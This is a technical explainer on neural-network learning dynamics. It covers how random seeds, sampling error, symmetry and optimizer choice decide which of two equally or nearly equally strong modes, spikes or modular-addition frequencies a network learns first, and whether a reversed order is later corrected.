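Some of the change in the measured strengths is the same in every sample. Lampinen and Ganguli treat the training data as a few true modes plus a large random matrix, and use random matrix theory to relate the true strengths to the measured ones. For a square matrix, in units where pure noise produces singular values up to 2, a true strength s above 1 becomes s + 1/s. Strengths of 2.1 and 2 thus become 2.58 and 2.5, and the gap falls from 5% to 3%. This shift never reverses the order of two strengths, but it brings them closer together, which gives the initial weights and the batches more influence over which mode is learned first.

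If the inputs are random Gaussians that have not been adjusted to be uncorrelated within the sample, a strength measured from n examples has variance (2s² + σ²)/n. The same factor, 2s² + σ², appears in the batch noise at the start of training. When a network sees each example only once, sampling error and batch noise are the same source of randomness. In the earlier example with η/b of 0.001, a mode grows to ordinary size over about 6,900 examples, and the sampling error of those examples has exactly the variance calculated above for batch noise. A reversal caused by batch noise therefore means that the first few thousand examples happened to favour the weaker mode.

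Repeated passes through a fixed dataset reduce the effect of batch noise but not the sampling error in the strengths. Each pass uses every example once, so the random pushes on a small mode nearly cancel over a whole pass, whatever the order of the examples. If the mode takes many passes to grow, the estimate for fresh batches greatly overstates the effect of shuffling. The appendix to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* gives a related correction for a single batch. Drawing b of N examples without replacement multiplies the noise variance by (N − b)/(N − 1), which is zero when the batch is the whole dataset.

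A seed that redraws the data can therefore produce reversals that a seed for the initial weights can't. In the case with 10,000 examples, if two true strengths near 1 differ by 1%, the truly weaker feature has the larger measured strength in about 24% of datasets. Its measured mode may also mix the two features, since errors of this size can rotate the directions of close modes. If the measured gap is large enough, a very wide network trained on full batches would then learn the weaker feature first, or a mixture that leans towards it, from almost any initial weights. Ten runs on one dataset could therefore all agree on the opposite order from ten runs on another.

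## What is learned first when two strengths are exactly equal?

When two features have exactly the same strength, only chance can decide which one the network learns first. In some tasks the tied features are still distinct, and each run learns them in a definite order. But if two singular values of a linear network's task are equal, the data don't single out two particular modes, so the order is defined only once an observer has chosen which modes to track.

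### Equal singular values leave the modes undefined

Suppose the canary in the toy dataset scores 1 for flying and 0 for swimming, and the salmon scores the reverse. Both singular values are then 1. The table is still the sum of the "alike" mode and the "contrast" mode, but it is also the sum of a mode that pairs canary with flying and a mode that pairs salmon with swimming. Rotating the input and output directions by the same angle gives infinitely many other equally valid pairs of modes.

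Two observers can therefore disagree about the same training run. When both strengths equal s, the matrix equation that Min and Vidal solved becomes dW/dt = 2W(s − W), where W is the network's input-output map. The eigenvectors of W stay fixed, and the map's strength along each follows its own S-shaped curve. Suppose a seed starts the map with strength four millionths along the alike direction and one millionth along the contrast direction.

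| Modes the observer tracks | Half-learning times |
|---|---|
| Alike and contrast | 6.21 and 6.91 |
| Canary–flying and salmon–swimming | 6.56 and 6.56 |

One mode is clearly ahead when we track the first pair, but the two curves are identical when we track the second, because each direction in the second pair is an equal mixture of alike and contrast.

With Gaussian weights, the map's own directions are equally likely to lie at any angle. The lead is largest when measured along them. Averaging over all angles shows that, in a wide network, it is π/2 times the lead in a basis chosen beforehand. With 100 hidden neurons, the leading direction typically starts about 1.28 times as strong as the other and reaches half strength only 0.12 time units earlier. (These figures are calculated here and are not published results.)

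According to *To Use or not to Use Muon*, gradient descent learns the whole subspace of a repeated singular value at the same time, so m equal values raise the rank of the map by m in one stage. This is accurate when the initial weights are very small. Shrinking them lengthens the wait before learning but doesn't change the delay between directions with equal singular values, so that delay becomes negligible relative to the wait.

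Ben Arous and colleagues proved a similar result for equally strong spikes in noisy matrices, the case p = 2. Rotating the spikes among themselves leaves the signal unchanged, so no algorithm can identify the individual spikes. If the number of noisy matrices is large compared with (ln d)³, where d is the dimension, then with a probability that tends to one as d grows, the guesses end up spanning the same space as the spikes. The guesses become a rotated copy of the spikes, and a single guess usually points somewhere between several of them.

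In the simulation, the overlaps between spikes and guesses grew at similar rates, and no overlap that grew early suppressed the others. There is still an order among the eigenvalues of MMᵀ, where M is the matrix of overlaps. These eigenvalues are the squared cosines of the angles between the space spanned by the spikes and the space spanned by the guesses, so they all equal 1 when the two spaces coincide. Each eigenvalue θ starts at around 1/d and grows at a rate proportional to θ(1 − θ). The eigenvalue that starts largest therefore stays largest until all of them approach 1.

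This lead can be large. For two spikes and two guesses with independent Gaussian overlaps, a direct calculation shows that the larger eigenvalue starts at least 14 times as large as the smaller in half of all runs. In those runs, one direction in the space spanned by the spikes starts well ahead, but that direction depends on the seed and almost never coincides with a spike.

### Why tied modes also stay mixed between layers

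In a deeper linear network, the directions of tied modes can also differ from one layer to the next. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* derives how far they can differ from a quantity that gradient flow conserves, the imbalance WᵢWᵢᵀ − Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ between neighbouring weight matrices. Small initial weights make the size of this imbalance, β, small. Consider two modes whose squared singular values within a layer differ by g. Let Θ be the average squared overlap between one mode's direction in one layer and the other mode's direction in the next. Then, approximately,

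Θ ≤ β² / (2g²).

When β is 0.04, the mixing is at most 0.5% if the difference g is 0.4, but can be as much as 50% if g is 0.04. At an exact tie, the bound no longer applies. The tied directions still span a space nearly perpendicular to all the other modes, but they need not match up individually.

This bound explains why neighbouring layers lost alignment in the survey's simulation with paired strengths, where the strengths within a pair were 0.1 apart and the imbalance was 0.04. The layers aligned when the strengths were 1.5 apart. A researcher who follows "mode 1" through the layers of a network with nearly equal strengths may therefore be following different mixtures in different layers.

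### Ties between separate features

For tensors of order 3 or more, equal strengths don't make the spikes interchangeable with their mixtures. Take two perpendicular spikes of strength 1 and a guess in their plane, at angle φ to the first. The signal's agreement with the guess is

cosᵖ φ + sinᵖ φ.

For p = 2 this equals 1 at every angle, so every direction in the plane is equally good. For p = 3 it is 1 at either spike but 0.71 halfway between them, and for p = 4 the halfway value falls to 0.5. In both of these cases the spikes are separate maxima, and a guess has to move toward one of them to increase this value.

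Ben Arous and colleagues simulated this without noise, using four spikes of strength 1, four guesses and p = 3. The guesses converged one after another, each to a different spike. Because the strengths were equal, greedy maximum selection depended only on the initial overlaps, so these determined the order. The published plot shows a single run, but a different random start could have produced any of the 24 possible orders.

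Spikes of equal strength can also be learned noticeably one after another. For p = 3, the time to recover a spike is inversely proportional to the initial overlap between the guess and the spike. If the first two guess-spike pairs selected start with overlaps of 2.0/√d and 1.6/√d, the second takes 25% longer in any dimension. For p = 2, the delay between tied directions shrinks as a fraction of the total time as d grows.

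Both kinds of tie can occur in a single training run. For example, the network that Zhou and colleagues analysed first learns the space spanned by its equally strong directions and later separates them.

What is learned first also depends on the architecture. If a linear network has separate weights for each mode, rotating the modes no longer gives an equivalent network. Modes with equal singular values then behave like separate features, and the one with the larger initial value is learned first.

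### Why each feature comes first in half of all runs

We can find the probability of each order from symmetry, without solving the training equations. In the tied toy dataset, for example, swapping canary with salmon and flying with swimming exchanges learning that canaries fly with learning that salmon swim.

1. The swap leaves the dataset unchanged, because each animal has one ability and the scores are the same.
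2. Exchanging the two columns of W₁ and the two rows of W₂ applies the same swap to the network. If all the weights are independent draws from one distribution, the swapped weights are exactly as likely as the originals.
3. Gradient descent has no preference for particular inputs or outputs. From swapped initial weights, every later step is the swapped version of the original step.
4. Every run that learns the canary's ability first therefore has an equally likely mirror image that learns the salmon's ability first. The two outcomes have the same probability. With continuous random weights the chance of finishing at exactly the same moment is zero, so each probability is one half.

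The conclusion also holds when training on random batches, because the mirrored sequence of batches is as likely as the original one. The argument doesn't require small initial weights or a wide or linear network. For the four equal spikes, swapping any two gives another equally likely run, so each of the 24 orders has probability 1/24.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) gives a general proof of the central step. If the initial weights have a symmetric distribution and training respects the symmetry, the distribution of weights over all runs stays symmetric throughout training, even though most individual networks are not symmetric. The proof covers networks of finite width and stochastic gradient descent. An earlier paper, *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024), relied on the limit of infinite width and noted that an average over a limited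 number of networks is only approximately symmetric. Likewise, each order of learning has a probability of one half, but ten runs need not split five to five.

### When the data or the architecture favours one side

A sample from a symmetric data source is rarely symmetric itself. In the earlier case, with 10,000 examples and label noise of standard deviation 1, sampling error shifts each entry of the correlation matrix by about 0.01. If two modes both have a true strength of 1, these shifts typically make their measured strengths differ by about 1.7%. Sampling error also determines the directions of the two measured modes, which the true matrix does not determine.

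If every run uses that one dataset, the formula for the initial weights predicts that a network with 100 hidden neurons will learn the stronger measured mode first in about 86% of runs. Researchers can restore the even split by having the seed also redraw the data, or by augmenting the dataset with a swapped copy of every example, which makes the sample exactly symmetric.

The architecture must also allow the swap. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* gives the example of image networks that slide small filters across a picture. If the filters have an asymmetric shape, rotating one by 90 degrees can produce a filter that the network can't represent. The network then has no rotated counterpart, and the argument fails even if the images are perfectly symmetric.

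### Which initial weights and optimizers preserve the symmetry

Hand-made initial weights can favour one feature. If an experimenter fixes the initial weights and varies only the order of the data, those weights may also give one feature a head start in every run, so the runs needn't split evenly between the features. The symmetry argument applies to runs that each draw new initial weights.

The conditions are stricter for transformations more general than a swap. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) lists them for fully connected networks, and *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) states similar conditions for plain gradient descent.

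| Transformation of the inputs | Initial weights it requires | Optimizers that respect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Independent, from one distribution | Gradient descent, AdaGrad, Adam |
| Flipping signs | Distribution symmetric about zero | Gradient descent, AdaGrad, Adam |
| Rotation | Independent Gaussian | Gradient descent, with or without momentum |

If only the inputs change, the requirement on the initial weights applies just to the first layer. The animal swap also exchanges outputs, so the last layer must meet the requirement too. Weights drawn uniformly from an interval around zero meet the requirements in the first two rows but not the one in the third.

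Rotations matter here because they turn one choice of tied modes into another. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) explains that rotating both the data and the initial weights rotates the entire run of gradient descent. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, computed from squared gradients. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that reordering the coordinates reorders Adam's run in the same way, but rotating them does not always rotate it.

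Adam's first step shows why, because it moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by about the same amount, in the direction that reduces the error. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a step proportional to (1, 0), and reordering the gradient to (0, 1) reorders the step in the same way. But rotating the gradient by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71), gives a step proportional to (1, 1), which is 41% longer than the original step.

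This doesn't change the even split for the canary and the salmon, because exchanging the two animals is a reordering and a sign flip turns "alike" into "contrast". Adding a horse that only runs, with a score of 1, gives three tied modes. One possible set of modes includes "all three alike", with input direction (1, 1, 1)/√3, and "canary against salmon", with direction (1, −1, 0)/√2. With Gaussian weights and gradient descent, these two have equal chances of coming first because a rotation or reflection can exchange them. No reordering or sign flip can do this, because only one of the directions contains a zero. With Adam, we therefore can't tell from symmetry which of these two is more likely to come first, although symmetry still guarantees equal chances for the three animals' individual abilities.

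Adam is also sensitive to rotations inside the network that don't affect the network's output. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of hidden coordinates in their attention layers. Each pair kept computing the same function under gradient descent, but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their attention weights differed by 56%. Singh didn't measure the order of learning, but the result suggests that the seed could affect it in another way, since two starts with identical initial overlaps can still learn differently under Adam.

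In many discrete tasks, the only symmetries that matter are permutations. For modular addition, *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that both gradient descent and Adam are equivariant under the relevant permutations.

### What happens if nothing breaks the tie

If the data, the initial weights and every training step are exactly symmetric, neither feature is learned first. In a linear network this can be harmless. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* builds the initial weight matrices from the modes of the data and gives every mode the same starting value, plus a small amount of noise. Without the noise, modes of equal strength would have followed identical learning curves and still reached their full strength. The noise alone determined the order among them.

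An unbroken tie between separate features can prevent the network from learning either one properly. Suppose a single neuron with a fourth-degree link is learning two hidden directions of equal strength. If its overlaps with the two directions start exactly equal, they stay equal, and the neuron ends up pointing halfway between the directions. There it can remove only an eighth of the error, while aligning with either direction would remove half. The halfway point is a saddle, so even a tiny difference between the overlaps grows until the neuron turns towards one of the directions.

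Batch noise usually creates such a difference. In the tied toy dataset, a random batch of 32 examples contains 16 canaries and 16 salmon only 14% of the time. Any other batch pushes one animal's mode harder than the other's.

Batch noise can't break a tie between identical neurons. *SPARKLING* (2026), a study of how to widen a network during training, considers new neurons that are exact copies of old ones. Every batch gives a neuron and its copy the same gradient, so if the optimizer's stored averages are also identical, the two receive the same updates and never separate. Muon's orthogonalization step doesn't separate them either. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general result that a network starting from an exactly symmetric state trains like a smaller model, and gradient methods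 can't move it out of that state.

This kind of tie can limit which features the network learns at all. If every hidden neuron in a linear network starts with the same weights, the network behaves as though it had one hidden neuron. On the tied toy dataset, it learns one direction, which the shared initial weights determine, and never learns the other.

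## Which frequency does a network learn first in modular addition?

Modular addition is addition on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 makes 2, because the count starts again after 6. Networks learn this task by fitting waves around the clock, and a wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes in one turn. If the number of hours, p, is prime and the inputs treat all numbers alike, every frequency is equally likely to be learned first, and which one is depends on the random seed. Other ways of presenting the numbers strengthen some frequencies, and if one is clearly the strongest, the network learns it first in almost every run.

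The network receives two numbers, a and b, and gives a score to each of the p possible answers. The inputs are usually one-hot, meaning each number has its own input, as each animal did in the toy dataset. There are only p² possible pairs of numbers, so a network can train on all of them.

### How waves add numbers

A wave of frequency k assigns each number a the value cos(ωa + φ), where ω = 2πk/p and the phase φ shifts the wave. Frequencies k and p − k produce the same set of waves, so an odd p has (p − 1)/2 distinct nonzero frequencies, which is 3 for p = 7 and 11 for p = 23.

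Take a neuron that squares its total input and whose input weights follow such a wave. For the pair a and b, its activity is

(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ))².

Multiplying out the square gives several terms, including cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ), which depends only on the sum of the two numbers. If the neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(ωc + 2φ), the neuron's contribution to the score of c contains ½ cos(ω(a + b − c)), which peaks when c is the right answer.

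He, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that most of the other terms cancel if many neurons share a frequency and their phases spread evenly around the circle. Two terms remain at half the height, peaking at c = 2a and c = 2b, but the right answer still gets the highest score once all frequencies contribute.

A single frequency barely distinguishes neighbouring answers. With p = 23 and frequency 1, the wave cos(ω(a + b − c)) is 1 at the right answer and 0.96 at the closest wrong ones. Adding the waves of all 11 frequencies gives 11 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one.

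### Why all frequencies tie when p is prime

Choose a number u between 1 and p − 1 and rename every number a as ua, again counting around the clock. If p is prime, no two numbers get the same new name. The sums also remain correct, because ua + ub = u(a + b). For p = 7 and u = 3, the new names are:

| Old name | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

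For example, 2 + 4 = 6 becomes 6 + 5 = 4, which is also correct on this clock. The renaming leaves the task unchanged but turns each wave into another. Replacing a by 3a turns a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency 3. Frequency 3 becomes 9, which is the same as 2, and frequency 2 becomes 6, which is the same as 1.

Renaming only reorders the one-hot inputs and the outputs, so the mirror-image argument for the canary and the salmon also applies here. If the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution, every run that learns frequency 1 first has an equally likely counterpart that learns frequency 2 first and another that learns frequency 3 first. Each frequency therefore comes first with probability 1/3. For any odd prime p, renaming can turn any frequency into any other, so each comes first with probability 2/(p − 1), or 1/11 for p = 23.

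However, this argument doesn't show that every complete order is equally likely. For p = 7, renaming connects the order 1, 2, 3 with 3, 1, 2 and 2, 3, 1. It also connects 1, 3, 2 with 3, 2, 1 and 2, 1, 3. No renaming connects the first set of orders with the second, so a network that learns frequency 1 first could learn frequency 3 second more often than frequency 2.

One possible cause arises in neurons with a ReLU, the function that outputs zero for negative inputs. He and colleagues found that when one frequency dominates such a neuron, small amounts of its multiples also appear. They calculated that the amount of the rth multiple falls roughly as 1/r². For p = 7, three times frequency 1 is frequency 3, so learning frequency 1 might give frequency 3 a slight head start. In squaring neurons with small weights, each frequency grows separately and this effect is absent.

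### Clocks with a composite number of hours

If p is composite, fewer renamings work, because multiplying by a number that shares a factor with p gives several numbers the same name. On a 15-hour clock, multiplying by 3 turns both 0 and 5 into 0. The renamings that still work split the seven frequencies into three classes: {1, 2, 4, 7}, {3, 6} and {5}.

Symmetry guarantees a tie between frequencies within each class, but not between classes. For example, frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so it distinguishes numbers only by their remainder after division by 3. Renaming the numbers cannot turn it into frequency 1, which distinguishes all 15.

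In squaring networks, the classes can tie anyway. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 1,024 squaring neurons on the 15-hour clock, and nearly equal numbers of neurons settled on each of the seven frequencies. They also prove that a neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the frequencies if its weights start in uniformly random directions. This is because the growth equations, given in the section after next, contain a frequency's initial size and phases but not the frequency itself.

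ReLU neurons may behave differently because they leak signal into multiples of their frequency. Tripling frequency 5 gives 15, which is constant modulo 15 and carries no information, while tripling frequency 1 gives another useful wave. The classes of frequencies could therefore have different chances of being learned first.

When p is even, there is an additional frequency, p/2, whose wave alternates between 1 and −1. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for how strongly the task can pull on a neuron at each frequency. With one-hot inputs, the formula implies that the pull on p/2 can be √2 times as strong as on any other frequency. The network won't necessarily learn p/2 first more often, though, because p/2 has only one random initial coefficient, while every other frequency has two, one for its cosine and one for its sine. The initial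 overlap therefore tends to be smaller for p/2.

### When some sums are missing

In many experiments, the network trains on a random part of the p² sums and is tested on the rest. This breaks the symmetry. Suppose a training set for the seven-hour clock lacks only 1 + 2. Tripling every number moves the gap to 3 + 6, so the renamed training set differs from the original, and the frequencies no longer have to tie.

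For a squaring neuron with matching phases, the strength of a frequency is an average over the training sums. In a rough calculation with p = 23, leaving out a random quarter of the 529 sums typically shifts this average by about 5%, and the difference between two frequencies by about 7%. If every run uses the same split, one frequency may have this small advantage in all of them. If the seed also redraws the split, each frequency again has an equal chance of being learned first over all runs.

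He and colleagues trained a network on three-quarters of the sums with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The network first memorized the training sums and only later answered the unseen ones, a delay known as grokking. By the end of memorization, individual neurons had begun to favour single frequencies, with some noise in the others. Weight decay then removed the noise while the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing. The competition between frequencies was therefore well under way before the network could answer most of the truly unseen sums.

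### How frequencies compete inside a neuron

Any list of p random weights is a sum of waves of all frequencies, so every neuron starts with a little of each. In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons on all sums modulo p = 23, using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. By the end of training, each neuron's weights followed a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

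To explain how one frequency wins, they analysed squaring neurons with small initial weights. For a given frequency, let α be the size of its wave in a neuron's input weights and β its size in the output weights. Let D be twice the input phase minus the output phase. D is zero when the phases match as the addition method requires. Gradient flow then gives approximately

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D  and  dβ/dt = pα² cos D,

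while D itself moves towards zero. A frequency grows quickly if it starts large and its phases nearly match. If D starts beyond 90 degrees, cos D is negative and the wave shrinks until the phases have turned far enough.

These equations are the same for every frequency, so frequencies differ only in their initial sizes and phases. The percentage growth rate of α is 2pβ cos D, which rises as β grows. A small lead therefore widens, as in the depth model with N = 3. In one neuron that He and colleagues plotted, the winning frequency started with a comparatively large wave and a small phase mismatch, then quickly outgrew the others. They call this a lottery-ticket mechanism because each frequency's starting conditions are random.

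The proof shows that when all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch wins with high probability. When the sizes differ, solving the same equations shows how much a mismatch disadvantages a frequency. The next table assumes that α and β start equal.

| Initial phase mismatch | Growth time compared with no mismatch |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 90° | 1.21 |
| 150° | 1.97 |

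The growth time is inversely proportional to the initial size, so a frequency with a 90-degree phase mismatch can grow in the same time as a perfectly matched one if it starts 21% larger. Such differences are common, because the size of a wave in Gaussian weights varies by about half its average. Neither initial size nor phase alone therefore reliably predicts which frequency the network learns first.

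Frequencies compete within each neuron, and the network first learns the frequency of its fastest neuron. Squaring neurons differ greatly in speed. He and colleagues report that a few with favourable initial phases come to dominate the output, which makes the first frequency stand out. In their ReLU network, the final waves had similar sizes in all neurons, and each frequency had about 47 neurons on average, so the first frequency may lead the others only narrowly. They didn't count how often each frequency came first across seeds, so the claim that all frequencies have equal chances for p = 23 rests on the symmetry argument.

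### Why some networks keep only a few frequencies

A wide network can keep every frequency because it has enough neurons for all of them. A narrower one may miss some, and the seed determines which. If each neuron settles on one of 11 frequencies at random, a network with 512 neurons will almost never miss one. With 50 neurons, at least one is missing in about 9% of runs, and with 20 neurons, an average of 1.6 are missing.

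A network also needs several neurons for each frequency to cancel the unwanted terms. Six squaring neurons are enough to reproduce one frequency exactly, so 66 are enough for all 11 frequencies when p = 23. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks of many widths on different values of p, and some that were too narrow for an exact solution still performed well by finding partial solutions.

Weight decay can further reduce the number of frequencies the network uses. Once a few frequencies give the right answer a clear lead, little error remains to make the others grow, but weight decay continues to shrink them. The frequencies that fall behind early may therefore disappear, and a different seed would leave a different set.

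A test by He and colleagues suggests that weight decay does not simply favor solutions with few frequencies. They built networks of 128 neurons by hand, all with the same overall weight scale, and varied only the number of frequencies.

| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All 11 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Using all 11 frequencies gave by far the lowest loss for weights of the same size. If a trained network keeps only a few, the more likely explanation is that the frequencies that grew first removed the error that would have made the others grow. The number kept would then result at least partly from the order of learning.

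The first frequency a network learns is equally likely to be any of the 11, but the remaining ten need not be equally likely to come second. When p is prime, renaming turns any single frequency into any other, so all single-frequency networks should do equally well apart from differences in phase. In the test, their losses varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.09 for pairs of frequencies. The 55 possible pairs fall into five groups, and renaming can't turn a pair from one group into a pair from another, so some pairs may work better together than others.

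### From a random order to a fixed one

One-hot inputs make all frequencies equally strong. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies more general inputs. It represents the number a by taking a fixed list x of p values and shifting it cyclically by a places. The network has to output the shifted list that represents a + b. If x has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, these are the usual one-hot inputs. The discrete Fourier transform of x gives the magnitude of each frequency, which is how much of that wave x contains.

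Their theory describes squaring networks with tiny initial weights. At first, each neuron turns towards a direction in which its output correlates well with the remaining error. They call this correlation the neuron's utility. Eventually a neuron grows abruptly, the error drops, and the remaining neurons respond to the error that is left. If frequency k has magnitude mₖ, the highest utility a neuron can reach with it is

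√(2/(27p³)) · mₖ³.

The magnitude appears cubed because each of the two inputs and the output contributes one factor. Kunin and colleagues conclude that networks learn frequencies in decreasing order of magnitude. They tested this with p = 20 and an x made of three waves, with magnitudes of 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. A network with 18 neurons learned the frequencies in that order. This was an easy case because the utilities were in the ratio 64 to 8 to 1.

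With one-hot inputs, all magnitudes are 1 and every frequency has the same utility (apart from p/2 if p is even). The theorem by Kunin and colleagues identifies the frequencies with the highest utility but gives no rule for choosing among tied frequencies. Marchetti and colleagues explicitly assume in their extension to other tasks that no two scores are equal.

The theorem's further claim that the utility has no other local maxima can't be right, because every frequency present in x is a local maximum. If a neuron has all its weight in one frequency and moves a small fraction ε of it into another, it loses utility in proportion to ε² but gains only in proportion to ε³, because the utility multiplies three weights together. A neuron that starts close to a weak frequency can therefore stay with it, whereas the theorem implies that almost every neuron turns towards the strongest. The network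 still has a strong tendency to learn frequencies in decreasing order of magnitude, but this depends on the gaps between magnitudes and on the number of neurons.

The seven-hour clock shows how the learning order changes from random to fixed. Let x contain a 1 with the value h on either side, so that each number's input overlaps with those of its neighbours. The magnitude of frequency k is then 1 + 2h cos(2πk/7). At h = 0 the inputs are one-hot and all frequencies have the same magnitude. As h increases from 0, frequency 1 becomes the strongest.

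To estimate how often a neuron learns frequency 2 before frequency 1, suppose that its three sets of weights start with the same random size and matching phases at each frequency. The time to learn a frequency is then inversely proportional to the weights' initial size at that frequency times the cube of the frequency's magnitude. If frequency 1 has r times the magnitude of frequency 2, a single neuron learns frequency 2 first with probability 1/(1 + r⁶).

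| h | Magnitudes of frequencies 1, 2 and 3 | Frequency 2 ahead of 1, one neuron | Frequency 2 ahead of 1, 18 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 1.06, 0.98, 0.91 | 38% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 1.12, 0.96, 0.82 | 27% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.62, 0.78, 0.10 | 1% | below 0.1% |

These percentages come from the simplified model and are not published results. Real neurons also start with mismatched phases, which adds randomness. Their three sets of weights have separate random sizes, which partly average out. Still, the model has no sharp boundary between a random order and a fixed one. Even a slight overlap between neighbouring numbers favours frequency 1, and adding neurons strengthens this effect.

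### Beyond clocks

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks based on groups. A group is a set of operations in which combining any two gives an operation in the set, and each can be undone by an operation in the set. The rotations of a clock form a group, and so do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, known as S₅. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations. The simplest representations, called irreducible, correspond to the frequencies in modular addition.

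Before these theories existed, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda asked in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) whether networks trained on the same group always learn the same representations. They trained a one-hidden-layer ReLU network and a transformer on seven groups, with four seeds each. The groups were clocks with 113 and 118 hours, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S₅, S₆ (the 720 rearrangements of six objects) and A₅ (the 60 even rearrangements of five). They also trained the ReLU network on S₅ with 50 seeds.

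All the networks used the same general method, but the seed affected which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Transformers learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, although they had more parameters. In the 50 runs on S₅, the network most often learned two representations.

On S₅, networks consistently learned the one-dimensional "sign" representation first, which records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd. In the run that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, it appeared around epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the four-dimensional "standard" representation appeared around epoch 50,000. Networks generally learned lower-dimensional representations earlier, but not always, and two networks could learn the same representations in different orders.

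The formula from Marchetti and colleagues explains part of this pattern. With one-hot inputs and two operations to combine, the best score for an n-dimensional representation of S₅ is proportional to 1/√n.

| Representation of S₅ | Dimension | Relative score | How often networks learned it in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1.00 | Among the two most common |
| Standard | 4 | 0.50 | Among the two most common |
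| Standard times sign | 4 | 0.50 | Less often |
| Two others | 5 | 0.45 | Less often |
| One other | 6 | 0.41 | Never |

The sign representation has twice the score of any other, while the rest lie within about 22% of each other. A network should therefore usually learn sign first, and chance should play a larger part in the order after that. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that such small differences made the preference for low dimensions hard to detect in 2023. The preference grows with the number of operations to combine, so with four instead of two, sign would score eight times as high as the standard representation.

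But a factor of two in the score alone can't explain why standard took about 200 times as long as sign. The theory assumes that the network trains on every combination without weight decay, whereas Chughtai and colleagues used weight decay and held some combinations back for testing. Their networks memorized the training data quickly, then moved gradually to the general method.

The formula also gives equal scores to the two four-dimensional representations, yet the networks learned the standard one more often. No renaming of S₅ turns one representation into another, so symmetry doesn't require networks to learn the two equally often. All seeds used the same training data, so the choice of held-out combinations could also have favoured the standard representation in every run. Repeating the experiment with a new split for each seed would test this.

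## Is a reversed order corrected later in training?

A linear network with enough hidden neurons eventually learns both modes, whichever came first, so the finished network shows no sign of a reversal. If the network can represent only one mode and has learned the weaker one, it eventually switches to the stronger. When the strengths are close, this switch can take much longer than the original learning. In some nonlinear models, the switch never happens.

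### When the network has room for both features

With one hidden layer and strengths near 1, a reversal is hard to see even while it lasts. A mode of strength 1 grows by at most 0.5 per time unit, so if the weaker mode reaches half strength 0.2 time units before the stronger one, its lead never exceeds about 10% of full strength.

A reversal is much easier to see in the depth model with N = 3 and separate weights for each feature. If the strengths are 2 and 1, and the stronger feature's weight starts at 0.01 and the weaker one's at 0.03, the model learns the weaker feature at about time 97 and the stronger one at about time 149. Between these times it has removed only a fifth of the squared error, whereas it would have removed four-fifths at the same stage if it had learned the features in the usual order. Stopping training during this plateau gives a noticeably worse model, but after time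 149 the order no longer matters.

Batch noise doesn't change this outcome. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* derives where each mode settles if the modes stay separate. Without label noise, every mode settles at its full strength, as it does under gradient flow. With label noise, each mode's strength keeps fluctuating, but its long-run distribution doesn't depend on which mode was learned first.

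Training can also discard something it learned early. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) studies networks in which each input's coefficient is the product of its own two weights. In an example with two correlated inputs, the correct coefficients are −0.2 and 2. During training, the first coefficient rises to 0.2, which has the wrong sign, then returns to zero as the second rises to 1.6. Both reach their correct values only later. With input correlations that reproduce these numbers, the first coefficient stays at zero ten times as long as it stayed at 0.2. The data determine this whole sequence, so the seed doesn't cause the reversal.

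### When there is room for only one mode

A linear network with h hidden neurons can reproduce at most h modes. Saxe and colleagues point out that every choice of h modes gives a stationary point, but only the one with the h strongest modes is stable. A one-neuron network that has learned the weaker of two modes is therefore at a saddle, and even a small component of the stronger mode will grow.

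Their equations also determine how quickly it grows. Let a₁ and b₁ be the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights for the stronger mode, and a₂ and b₂ those for the weaker one. With the interaction terms included,

τ da₁/dt = s₁b₁ − (b₁² + b₂²)a₁  and  τ db₁/dt = s₁a₁ − (a₁² + a₂²)b₁.

Once the neuron has learned the weaker mode, a₂² and b₂² both equal s₂, while a₁ and b₁ are still small. Adding the two equations and dropping the smallest terms gives, for the average p₁ = (a₁ + b₁)/2,

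τ dp₁/dt = (s₁ − s₂)p₁.

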